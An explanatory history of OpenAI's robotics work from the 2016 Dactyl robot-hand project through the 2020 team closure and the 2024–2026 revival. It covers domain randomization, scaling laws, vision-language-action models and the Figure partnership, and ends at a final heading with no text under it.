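# What OpenAI's robotics work from 2016 to 2026 shows about its research strategy

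## 2016 to 2019: training a robot hand in simulation

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Its plans for reaching AGI have included robots at some times and not at others. In 2016, a few months after its founding, OpenAI made a household robot one of its main projects. In 2020 it closed its robotics team to concentrate on language models. It rebuilt the team from 2024, then broke it up again in November 2026 and moved the staff into other groups. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, the company said it did this because general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could now control robots directly.

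### A household robot as a testbed

The first of these decisions dates from June 2016, when Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published a short list of technical goals (OpenAI, 2016). They wanted a way to measure OpenAI's progress, a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that understood natural language, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. OpenAI planned to buy the robot off the shelf. Techniques for particular chores already existed, and OpenAI was betting that learning algorithms could become reliable enough to run a general-purpose robot. It also hoped "to develop general learning algorithms in the process", and called robotics "a good testbed for many challenges in AI". That is a weaker commitment to robotics than it looks, since a laboratory has reason to keep a testbed only while its researchers learn more from it than from the alternatives.

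OpenAI planned to use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward for success. This method trains a policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next action. At each time step *t* the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy receives a reward *r*ₜ. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy generates its own data by acting and doesn't need to be shown the right answer, so in principle the amount of experience depends only on how fast the trials can run.

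Training runs on a physical robot are slow, and things break. OpenAI worked around this with simulation-to-real transfer, training a policy in a simulator and then running it on a physical machine. OpenAI started with the tools. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, a history of the company's robotics work, lists Gym, a reinforcement learning toolkit from 2016, and Roboschool, a robot simulator from 2017. In a post on early transfer experiments, OpenAI said its results were more evidence that general-purpose robots could be built by training entirely in simulation, followed by a little self-calibration in the real world.

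Computing power was not yet the top priority in this plan. An early internal email that OpenAI later published describes large clusters as "very worth getting" but gives them "a less important role" than powerful ideas, a ranking that the robot hand project does not fit well.

### Dactyl and the block

OpenAI began its hand project, Dactyl, in May 2017 with the goal of solving a Rubik's Cube. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a simulated hand could solve the cube by July 2017. A year later, the real hand could manipulate only a solid block. Nearly all the difficulty was in making what worked in simulation work on the real hand.

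*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) described the block stage. The team used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered commercial model with 24 degrees of freedom, on sale since 2005. A block sits on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation. After each success a new target appears, until the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 successes in a row.

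A physics engine called MuJoCo simulated the hand. The simulation was rough. Its motors turned the joints directly, while the real hand pulls on tendons, and its contacts were rigid, while real fingertips deform. Every 80 milliseconds, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block and chose one of 11 settings for each of 20 joint controls. The reward at each step was *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁, where *d* is the angle between the block's orientation and its target, so the reward was positive when the block turned toward the target and negative when it turned away. Reaching a target added 5, and dropping the block subtracted 20.

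A policy trained in one inaccurate simulator tends to fail on the real machine because it learns the inaccuracies too. The team therefore used domain randomization, which meant varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy would also work in the real world. At the start of each attempt, the system drew new values and kept them fixed until the attempt ended. Masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the calibrated value, and friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times. The team also added sensor noise, delayed commands and gave the block small random shoves. They varied lighting, colours and camera positions for the separate network that located the block from three cameras.

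Because the physics stayed constant within an attempt, a policy with memory could infer the physics and adjust. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, they could use the network's internal state to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, and were right in 80% of cases.

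Randomization and memory both mattered on the real hand. With full randomization and memory, the median over ten trials was 13 successful rotations in a row, against 50 in simulation, though individual trials ranged from a single rotation to the full 50. The median fell to 0 without randomization and to between 3 and 3.5 without memory in the policy. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist outside the company, said she was "kind of amazed".

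Robustness required much more training. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience in one fixed simulation and about 100 years across all the randomized versions. Generating those 100 years took only about 50 hours, because 6,144 processor cores produced roughly two simulated years every hour while a machine with 8 GPUs updated the network.

### From the block to the Rubik's Cube

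Choosing the ranges of simulated conditions by hand had taken months. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the robot, and if they are too wide, it never learns. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) replaced the hand-tuning with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

Each varied quantity, such as friction, has a lower and an upper limit. At first the two are equal, set to a calibrated value, so the policy trains in a single simulated environment. The algorithm picks one quantity, sets it to one of its limits, draws all the others from their current ranges and counts how many goals the policy achieves. Once it has enough runs at that limit, it averages the counts, then moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average is high enough or back in if it is too low. By the end of training, the cube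 policy could handle gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the Earth's is 9.8) and cubes from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the idea on the block by training two policies for the same time with the same settings, one on hand-picked ranges and one on automatically chosen ones. On the real hand, the first averaged 2.7 successes and the second 13.3. A longer and larger automatic run reached a median of 42. They also retested the 2018 policy, whose transfer to the real hand had depended on hand-tuning. They had modified the hand's hardware since 2018, and the policy's median fell from 13 successes to 2.

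As before, the policy had memory, which it seems to have used. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the network's memory mid-trial, flip times rose sharply and then fell again. They also tested the physical hand while it wore a rubber glove, had fingers tied, or was prodded with a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several moves under each condition, but they did not measure how much its performance declined.

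A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed the sequence of moves needed to solve the cube, and the network learned only to carry them out. Each move either turned the top face by 90 degrees or flipped the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The team tested each policy on the physical hand with ten attempts at one fixed scramble. The hand started from a solved cube and worked towards the scrambled state, which is as hard as solving the scrambled cube. The first two policies below trained for about two weeks at a quarter of the usual computing scale, and the others trained for months.

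| Training | How the system read the face angles | Success, 15 face rotations | Success, 26 face rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
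| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Twenty-six rotations is the worst case, and hardly any scramble needs that many. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The jump from 0% to 60% is harder to attribute to chance. It came with far more computing power, but also with months of improvements to the simulator and the network, so computing power does not explain the whole improvement.

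### The argument over publicity

OpenAI announced the result on 15 October 2019 with a paper, a blog post and a polished video. News articles appeared the same day because reporters had seen the result before most researchers, as Liang and Kurenkov pointed out in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*. According to a Washington Post headline, the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, called the work impressive but mischaracterized. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) listed the objections: a conventional algorithm had solved the puzzle, the success rate was low, the cube contained sensors, and nothing showed that the skill carried over to other objects. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon found the research interesting but complained of "weapons-grade press releases"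 in a post that The Next Web quoted.

Sutskever replied that he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism". OpenAI had a fair defence on the solver. Its blog post named Kociemba's algorithm in the main text, and a footnote explained that the team had focused on perception and dexterous manipulation because those were still difficult for machines. Irpan (2019), a robot-learning researcher, agreed that the solver did not make the manipulation any easier, but noted that the video's narration left the solver out.

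Irpan found no mention in the blog post that the 60% figure required a cube with sensors that sent its face angles over Bluetooth. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the robotics work, said that results without the sensors existed but were weaker. When Marcus said the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered "Not true Gary." Marcus was right about the ten trials in OpenAI's paper, in which the camera-only system completed the shorter sequence twice but never the full one.

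### 114 million hours with one cube

Marcus's point about other objects mattered more for the household robot than the dispute over wording did. Simulation had removed the shortage of training experience. Akkaya and colleagues put the cube policy's total training at roughly 13,000 simulated years. Collecting that much experience on hardware in a year would take 13,000 robot hands running day and night without breaking.

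All of those hours, however, went into one puzzle and one hand design. Randomization varied the cube's size, weight and friction, but didn't introduce other kinds of objects, such as a mug or a shirt. The earlier block experiments had already shown that little carried over to other shapes. Andrychowicz and colleagues had to train the block policy further to handle an eight-sided prism, and it then reached a median of only 5 rotations. With a sphere, they never got more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not randomized the physics of rolling.

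Simulating new objects also took engineering time. The simulated cube consisted of 26 separate bodies with 66 degrees of freedom, and its builders had to bevel the edges before the faces would turn properly. Irpan noted a result in the paper's appendix that better modelling of the hand, including its tendons, raised performance from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. He concluded that domain randomization replaces some of the engineers' design time with GPU time but still requires a decent simulator. For a robot doing housework, engineers would have to repeat that effort for every kind of object it touched, or find some other source of variety. According to *Bye Bye Bots*, Zaremba later said that a lack of data had held the robotics work back.

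Other groups continued to use the method. *Isaac Gym* (2021) moved the physics simulation onto GPUs and reproduced OpenAI's block task, but only in simulation. *DeXtreme* (2022) used that simulator to train policies for a real hand, still with a cube as the object.

The project had also come to use far more computing. The cube policy trained for months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines of 32 cores each, eight times the GPUs and nearly five times the cores of the block experiments. It used the same training system as OpenAI Five, the company's program for the video game Dota 2, which had trained for about 40,000 simulated years. Irpan thought the real reason OpenAI insisted on simulation was that it liked problems where more computing improved results, and "real robots don't scale with compute". He could equally imagine computing growing fast enough to make randomized simulators sufficient for everything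 or the simulators never being more than a first step before real robot data. OpenAI's announcement, made about a year before the team was disbanded, ended with a recruitment notice and the claim that human-level dexterity was on the path to general-purpose robots.

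## 2020: closing the team to concentrate on language models

A year after that recruitment notice, in October 2020, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. Outsiders learned of it in 2021, when Zaremba, who had led the team, was a guest on a podcast about machine learning. The host asked why he had chosen robotics. "I disbanded the robotics team," Zaremba replied, according to the transcript, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*

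The delay explains why sources give different years. On 20 July 2021, Oitzman (2021) wrote in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* that the company had "recently disbanded" the team, which implies that it closed in 2021. But an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that "last October we decided not to pursue further robotics research", which puts the decision in 2020. In its year-end update of 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) described a year of "dramatic change and growth", including a new language model and a first commercial product, but did not mention robots.

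### Zaremba's argument

Zaremba said that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever it had access to data, and that many fields were rich in data, but robotics was not. The robotics team had started out believing it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". By 2021, Zaremba had come to think that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points".

Pretraining means training a model on a very large general dataset before giving it any specific task. Language models are usually pretrained to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. A model that does this well has learned a good deal about grammar, facts and how people write, and can attempt many tasks straight away. Developers can then apply other techniques, including reinforcement learning, to a model that is already fairly capable. The robot hand's policy was not pretrained, and robotics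 had no dataset comparable to the world's text.

Zaremba's figure of 100 was rhetorical, since he cited no experiment to support it. He presumably meant that reaching a given level of ability by trial and error alone would take far more resources than pretraining first. By 2020, OpenAI had good evidence that pretraining reduced the resources needed, but not that it reduced them by that much.

He had kept his faith in reinforcement learning. On the podcast he recalled that people had predicted existing methods had no chance at Dota 2, and that he was surprised when they worked after OpenAI ran them at sufficient scale. He still believed "quite strongly" in the robotics team's approach, and thought OpenAI would have continued the work if it had been a robotics company or had a different mission. But he thought some components were missing for a company trying to build AGI. Robotics also had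 several unsolved problems at once, and he preferred fields with only one or two.

The spokesperson gave VentureBeat a slightly different explanation, that reinforcement learning with human feedback was producing faster progress. In this method, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. Zaremba mentioned summaries of text as an early test case. The two explanations are compatible, because researchers interested in reinforcement learning could keep working on it with language models, which already had useful abilities and didn't need robot hardware that could break.

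### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Much of the evidence for pretraining came from two OpenAI papers published in 2020. For the first, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network). The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the models' prediction error fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

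L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens (words or pieces of words), of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. N_c is a fitted constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Its value depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The formula holds when the model has plenty of data and trains until it stops improving.

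Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, which cuts it by about 16%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct next token. At 15 billion parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the probability is about 14%. Halving the loss only by adding parameters would take roughly 9,000 times as many.

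Language models were attractive because their gains from scale were predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of data and computing power, and for a network of a given size, depth and width hardly mattered. A laboratory could therefore estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying to train it. Nobody could predict from the Rubik's Cube results how much another tenfold increase in computing power would help.

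Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra computing power mainly to train bigger models. Given ten times the computing power, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the training text. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, finding that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion.

A scaling law describes prediction error. The scaling hypothesis goes further and holds that larger models, trained on more data with more computing power, will keep gaining general abilities. GPT-3 was OpenAI's major test of this hypothesis. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They gave the models tasks purely as text, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt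 and no further training. Prediction error stayed close to the predicted curve over another hundredfold increase in computing power.

Performance on tasks improved as well. On LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.4% right with examples in the prompt, against a previous best of 68.0%. It did less well on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, scoring 29.9% against 44.5% for a specialised system that could look up documents. On some tasks that involved comparing two sentences, it did little better than chance. The results were still strong support for the scaling hypothesis, because GPT-3 had not been trained on any of these tasks.

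Brown and colleagues also noted that language models had no experience of video or physical interaction, which robots might have helped to provide. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. The researchers expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach its limits, and suggested learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning and adding images. OpenAI closed the robotics team five months later, so its leaders seem to have thought that a model could learn enough about the physical world without a body, at least for the time being.

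Bob McGrew worked on robotics at OpenAI and later became its head of research. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he recalled that once GPT-3 existed, the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally". OpenAI would do more pretraining, then add more kinds of input and output, and ultimately build a model that could use a computer. By his account, OpenAI began teaching GPT-3 to write code in January 2020, nine months before it closed the robotics team. The roadmap he recalled didn't include robots, though he was speaking about five years later.

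### Investors and a first product

Scaling was expensive, and OpenAI had begun as a non-profit. According to Fortune (2019), it was at a disadvantage against corporate laboratories whose parent companies ran cloud businesses, because they didn't have to pay market rates for server time. Elon Musk, its biggest initial donor, had also reduced his commitment in early 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in and any further returns went to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, largely in computing and staff. It still intended to develop technology and "not commercial products".

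Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said when it announced the deal that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license technology instead. On 3 October, twelve days before OpenAI unveiled the Rubik's Cube hand, Sam Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably still need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

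OpenAI had a product within a year. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built "exclusively for OpenAI" (quoted in TechTalks). On 11 June OpenAI opened an interface (API) that let outside developers send text to GPT-3 models and get text back. It started as a free two-month private trial, with sales to follow (The Next Web, *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, 2020). OpenAI (2020) called the interface a source of revenue and said it had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". On 22 September OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI closed the robotics team the following month.

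It is unclear whether OpenAI closed the team for money. VentureBeat suggested in 2021 that it had, pointing out that robotics was notoriously expensive. Rethink Robotics had shut down, and Boston Dynamics had passed from Google to SoftBank and was on its way to Hyundai. Zaremba, however, gave only technical reasons, and McGrew said that OpenAI had never pursued robotics for commercial motives and had meant it as a demonstration of the power of machine learning. McGrew's account doesn't rule out a financial motive, because a project with no commercial purpose is easy to cut once a company needs revenue.

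The commercial motive remains an inference, but a reasonable one, because OpenAI said that having a product had sharpened its focus. The technical and commercial reasons are also hard to separate, because both favoured GPT-3. The abundance of text gave the model its breadth, which also allowed OpenAI to sell it to developers with very different uses for it.

There is less evidence on how OpenAI divided its people and computers. In March 2019 its new company had around 100 employees, whom it grouped under capabilities, safety and policy without giving a separate figure for robotics. The spokesperson confirmed that the robotics staff moved to other projects. It is less clear whether language models also needed the team's computers. The cube project had run its simulations on ordinary processors and needed comparatively few GPUs, the chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Experienced researchers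 may well have been scarcer than computers.

### Could OpenAI have collected the data?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that when the team closed, "there was no path to data". Even 100 robots would have been "a giant operation" and would not have produced much data, he argued, and to work on robotics OpenAI would have had to become a robotics company, with a large staff to build and maintain the machines.

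Zaremba's own account was less absolute. Asked what he would do if he were running a robotics company, he said he would look for a big enough market and hire many people to operate the robots. The transcript is garbled here, but he seems to have meant teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. He would collect a million trajectories (recordings of a robot carrying out a task) and use supervised learning to train a model to copy them. He thought researchers were so excited about reinforcement learning that they almost shied away from this simpler method.

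His plan seems feasible by rough arithmetic. If each recording lasted a minute, a million of them would take about 17,000 hours. A hundred robots working eight hours a day could finish in three weeks, or perhaps a few months with breakdowns and time to reset the objects. OpenAI had a billion-dollar investor and could have afforded to try.

Matching the amount of data behind GPT-3 would have been much harder. At 250 words a minute, a person would need around 15 million hours to read 300 billion tokens, about 900 times as long as Zaremba's million recordings. Hours of reading and hours of robot movement aren't really comparable, but a gap this large still shows the difficulty. OpenAI could have collected enough data for one type of work, such as picking objects off a shelf. But a general-purpose robot model was what mattered for AGI, and OpenAI had no obvious way to collect enough data to build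 one as it had built GPT-3.

Calling data the bottleneck was therefore partly a judgement about cost and speed. Other laboratories judged differently, and Google kept collecting robot data. The founders of Skild AI, a robotics company, used large-scale data to build a general-purpose model for robots (Fortune, 2026). By 2023 Sutskever himself thought a path had opened for a company willing to build thousands or even hundreds of thousands of robots, give them slightly useful work and train models on the data they recorded. He said such a company would "need to really love robots".

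Others doubted that a shortage of data was the real problem. *Bye Bye Bots*, a short report on the closure, pointed out that infants have "only one body's worth of data to learn from", which would mean the weakness was in the algorithms. In the comments under Oitzman's article, Oliver Brock linked to videos of a robot doing similar in-hand manipulation without any learning. Both objections somewhat weaken the claim that robots inevitably need huge datasets, but neither gave OpenAI an alternative. Nobody had an algorithm that learned like an infant, and a skill that engineers designed by hand would have taught the company little about general learning.

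McGrew's later view gives the decision some support. He thinks robotics became easier because language models let people describe a task easily and vision models had improved. On that view, OpenAI was right to work on pretraining first, even if it left collecting robot data to others in the meantime.

"We started robots too early," Altman said on Bill Gates's podcast in January 2024, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*. He added that OpenAI had always planned to return to robotics. In 2021, neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson had described the closure as a pause.

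### What would have to change

Zaremba named two developments that could restart progress in robotics. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or video models might become as powerful as text models already were. He believed it would be much easier to train such video models to manipulate objects.

The problem with the second route was that processing video takes more computing than processing text, by "orders of magnitude" according to Zaremba. A word carries a lot of meaning in very few bits. Kaplan and colleagues' models chose each token from 50,257 possibilities, so each choice takes 16 bits to record. A single uncompressed colour image of 300 by 300 pixels takes about two million bits, and a robot would need several such images at a time.

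He also warned that these models would probably have to be huge, which would make them hard to run in real time. Brown and colleagues had already described models of GPT-3's size as expensive and inconvenient to run, and GPT-3 only had to produce text. A robot can't wait long for its next instruction. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, had received a new one every 80 milliseconds.

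## 2023 to October 2026: returning through partners, then OpenAI's own robots

OpenAI came back to robotics as an investor. In 2023 its Startup Fund led a $23.5 million funding round for 1X, a Norwegian company that makes humanoid robots, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*. On 29 February 2024 Figure, a Californian humanoid start-up, announced a $675 million round with money from Microsoft, Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's fund. OpenAI also agreed to build specialised models for Figure's robots. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, thought it would probably base them on its GPT language models, the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora.

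Altman had explained the reasoning a few weeks earlier, in the interview where he told Bill Gates that OpenAI had started on robots too early. He said the old team had been "dealing with bad simulators and breaking tendons", and that this distracted from the company's other work. OpenAI had come to think that it needed "intelligence and cognition" first and could adapt them to physical machines later. By 2024 its models were capable enough to sell, and a partner could handle the hardware.

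Thirteen days after the deal, Figure showed its robot holding a conversation and handling objects. Figure said an OpenAI model supplied the vision and language, while its own networks produced the fast hand movements. This division mattered a year later because the networks Figure had kept in-house were the hardest part to replace.

OpenAI also started hiring, and in spring 2024 it formed a new robotics team without its old ambition to run its own household robot. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024), the company planned to develop models that accept text along with other inputs, such as sensor readings, and to offer them to robot manufacturers. Oitzman (2024), in *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*, quoted a job posting for someone to train models for "our partners' robots" and to collect robot data. OpenAI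 was in an awkward position for a supplier because it was already competing for engineers with other companies in the same market.

### How a language model can move a robot

Zaremba had said that either a natural way to collect robot data or much stronger video models might restart robotics. A way to reuse models already trained on images and text came first. In July 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented RT-2, an early vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a pretrained vision and language model that developers train further on robot demonstrations so that it outputs movements.

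RT-2's designers wrote the robot's movements as text. They started with a model that could answer questions about photographs, which already turned an image and a sentence into a string of tokens, and trained it to produce a string of eight numbers. One number controls whether the robot stops, three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one sets how far it opens. Apart from the stop signal, each is a whole number from 0 to 255 that marks a position in a fixed range. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, each unit would equal about 0.8 millimetres.

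The training objective hardly changes from that of a language model. For a demonstration with camera image *o*, instruction *c* and recorded numbers *a*₁ to *a*₈, training reduces

L = −(1/8) Σₖ ln p(*a*ₖ | *o*, *c*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁)

This is the same average negative log probability that Kaplan and colleagues measured on text, except that the model predicts robot movements instead of the next word. When the model runs, it receives a view of the scene, outputs eight numbers for the robot to carry out, and then repeats the process with a new view.

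Google trained RT-2 on about 130,000 demonstrations recorded by 13 robots over 17 months. It kept web images and text in the training data so that the model would retain what it had learned in web-scale pretraining. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in tests with objects, backgrounds and rooms absent from the demonstrations. RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same demonstrations without that pretraining, succeeded 32% of the time.

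RT-2 could recognise a toy dinosaur even if nobody had shown the robot one, because the web is full of pictures of them. The Rubik's Cube policy had lacked this kind of knowledge. RT-2 did not learn new kinds of movement from the web, though, and could only apply the skills in its demonstrations to new things. It was also slow. The largest version chose one to three actions a second, compared with more than 12 for OpenAI's robot hand.

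Later VLAs were more capable. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence, a start-up that makes models for robots but not the robots themselves, showed its π0.7 model cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The training data contained only two relevant examples, according to 钛媒体. On some tasks the model succeeded about 85.6% of the time, compared with 90.9% for professional robot operators. Companies choose their own demonstrations, but the direction since RT-2 is clear enough. Pretraining had made each hour of robot data more useful, which weakened Zaremba's reason for staying out of robotics, although developers still needed to collect that data.

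### Learning physics from video

OpenAI's world-simulation group had another idea for getting around the shortage. Its leader, Aditya Ramesh, was a central figure in DALL-E and Sora. He also led the rebuilt robotics team, as the Chinese newsletter 42号电波 (2026) noted in *OpenAI 重新造机器人*. To predict how a video continues, a model has to learn some regularities of the physical world, such as that a cup pushed off a table falls. OpenAI hoped that a robot could also use what the model had learned.

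Video contains no motor commands, so a video model needs additional components to work as a robot policy. In one common method, the video model takes the robot's current camera image and an instruction such as "fold the towel", then generates a few seconds of video showing the robot doing it. A second network, trained on a smaller set of real robot recordings, compares neighbouring frames and estimates which movement would lead from one to the next. The robot makes that movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process. Because generating video is slow, engineers may instead run the large model in advance and train a small, fast policy to reproduce what it would do, which they call distillation.

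Covariant, founded by former OpenAI researchers, had already built something similar. According to SiliconANGLE, a robot using Covariant's RFM-1 model could generate a short video of the action before moving a box, and use the video to find an efficient way to move it.

Video models appealed to OpenAI because its engineers wouldn't have to model each new object by hand, as they had with the cube. A video model is a kind of simulator already trained on footage of millions of mugs and shirts. When OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, it called such models a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world.

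OpenAI also admitted that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering. A video can look convincing even when its physics is off by a few millimetres, but an error that small can stop a robot from inserting a plug. Ordinary footage also doesn't record force, friction or joint angles. Using video could therefore reduce the robot data OpenAI needed, but probably not eliminate it. OpenAI never completed the plan. According to 宋, it scaled back Sora and skipped the distillation step as its general-purpose models began to control robots themselves.

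### Why Figure left

In February 2025 Figure ended the partnership, after about a year. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, told TechCrunch that anyone who wanted to solve robot AI at scale in the real world had to build the AI and the robot together. He argued that Figure couldn't outsource its AI for the same reason it couldn't outsource its hardware. In March 2026 he said OpenAI had been unable to keep up the daily and weekly presence that work on physical machines required, and had preferred simulation (both remarks are in 钛媒体).

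There is a decent engineering case for owning the robot as well as the model. 42号电波 points out that the torque a joint can deliver limits how fast a policy can safely move the robot, and that slack in the gears changes the errors in millimetre-scale work. A policy that works on a cold motor also may not work two hours later, when the motor is hot. A company that supplies only the model has to train it to cope with these faults, while one that owns the robot can fix the joint or move a camera to make the task easier for the next model.

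Later in February Figure presented its own VLA, Helix, whose design shows how closely a robot's model and hardware fit together. A 7-billion-parameter network reads the camera images and the instruction seven to nine times a second and passes a summary to an 80-million-parameter network, which controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation. At 200 commands a second, sensor delays and each motor's response matter a great deal, and Figure knew its own hardware better than OpenAI could.

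Adcock also had a commercial reason to make this argument, since a robot company that owns its AI is worth more to investors than one that depends on another company's. Urwin (2025) reported in *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* that Figure was valued at $39 billion by September 2025. Other companies have done well without building robots. Skild AI, for example, reached an unaudited $100 million in annualised revenue within ten months and had more than 60 paying customers. But even Skild, the best commercial case for supplying only the model, bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies in April 2026, which brought it installed hardware and customers.

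Figure's departure exposed two weaknesses in OpenAI's position as a supplier. A robot maker could replace OpenAI's model once it had a good enough one of its own, and general vision and language ability was getting easier to find elsewhere. OpenAI also depended on its customer for data. Failures such as dropped cups and jammed drawers are among the most useful things a robot model can learn from, and they happened on Figure's robots.

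### A data lab in the finance building

OpenAI had begun moving towards hardware before Figure left. In January 2025 it applied for a trademark covering "user-programmable humanoid robots", according to Urwin, and started advertising robotics jobs again, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*. An earlier Decoder article, *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*, lists openings for a sensor engineer, a specialist in gearboxes and motors, and a technical project manager. That article still describes Figure as OpenAI's partner.

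The following month OpenAI opened a robot lab in San Francisco and kept quiet about it for almost a year. Business Insider revealed it in January 2026, in a report quoted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*. The lab shared a building with the finance team and employed around 100 data collectors, who taught a robotic arm to do household tasks. They worked in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

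The collectors used GELLO, a 3D-printed controller from the University of California, Berkeley, that costs less than $300. A person moves it by hand, and a full-sized arm copies the motion while the system records everything. The tasks included putting a rubber duck in a cup, loading a toaster and folding clothes. This resembled the plan Zaremba had sketched in 2021 for a hypothetical robotics company.

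If each of the 100 collectors recorded six useful hours a day, the lab would produce 600 hours daily and reach Zaremba's million one-minute recordings in about a month. A person would need 15 million hours to read GPT-3's training text, and the lab would take nearly 70 years to record that many hours. A lab of this size therefore makes sense only as a supplement to a pretrained model. OpenAI seems to have agreed, since it was also hiring for simulation at the time.

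In January 2026 robots were still a side project at OpenAI. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) quotes an insider as saying that "none of the hardware projects currently form part of the company's core mission." But the spending suggested growing ambitions. That month OpenAI asked US manufacturers for proposals to supply parts for robots, consumer devices and data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026). In March it leased a 202,000-square-foot warehouse in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco, with a power supply of more than 14,000 amps. TMTPost takes the power supply as a sign that OpenAI meant to put computers and robot test stations in the same building, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

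### OpenAI Robotics and the humanoid

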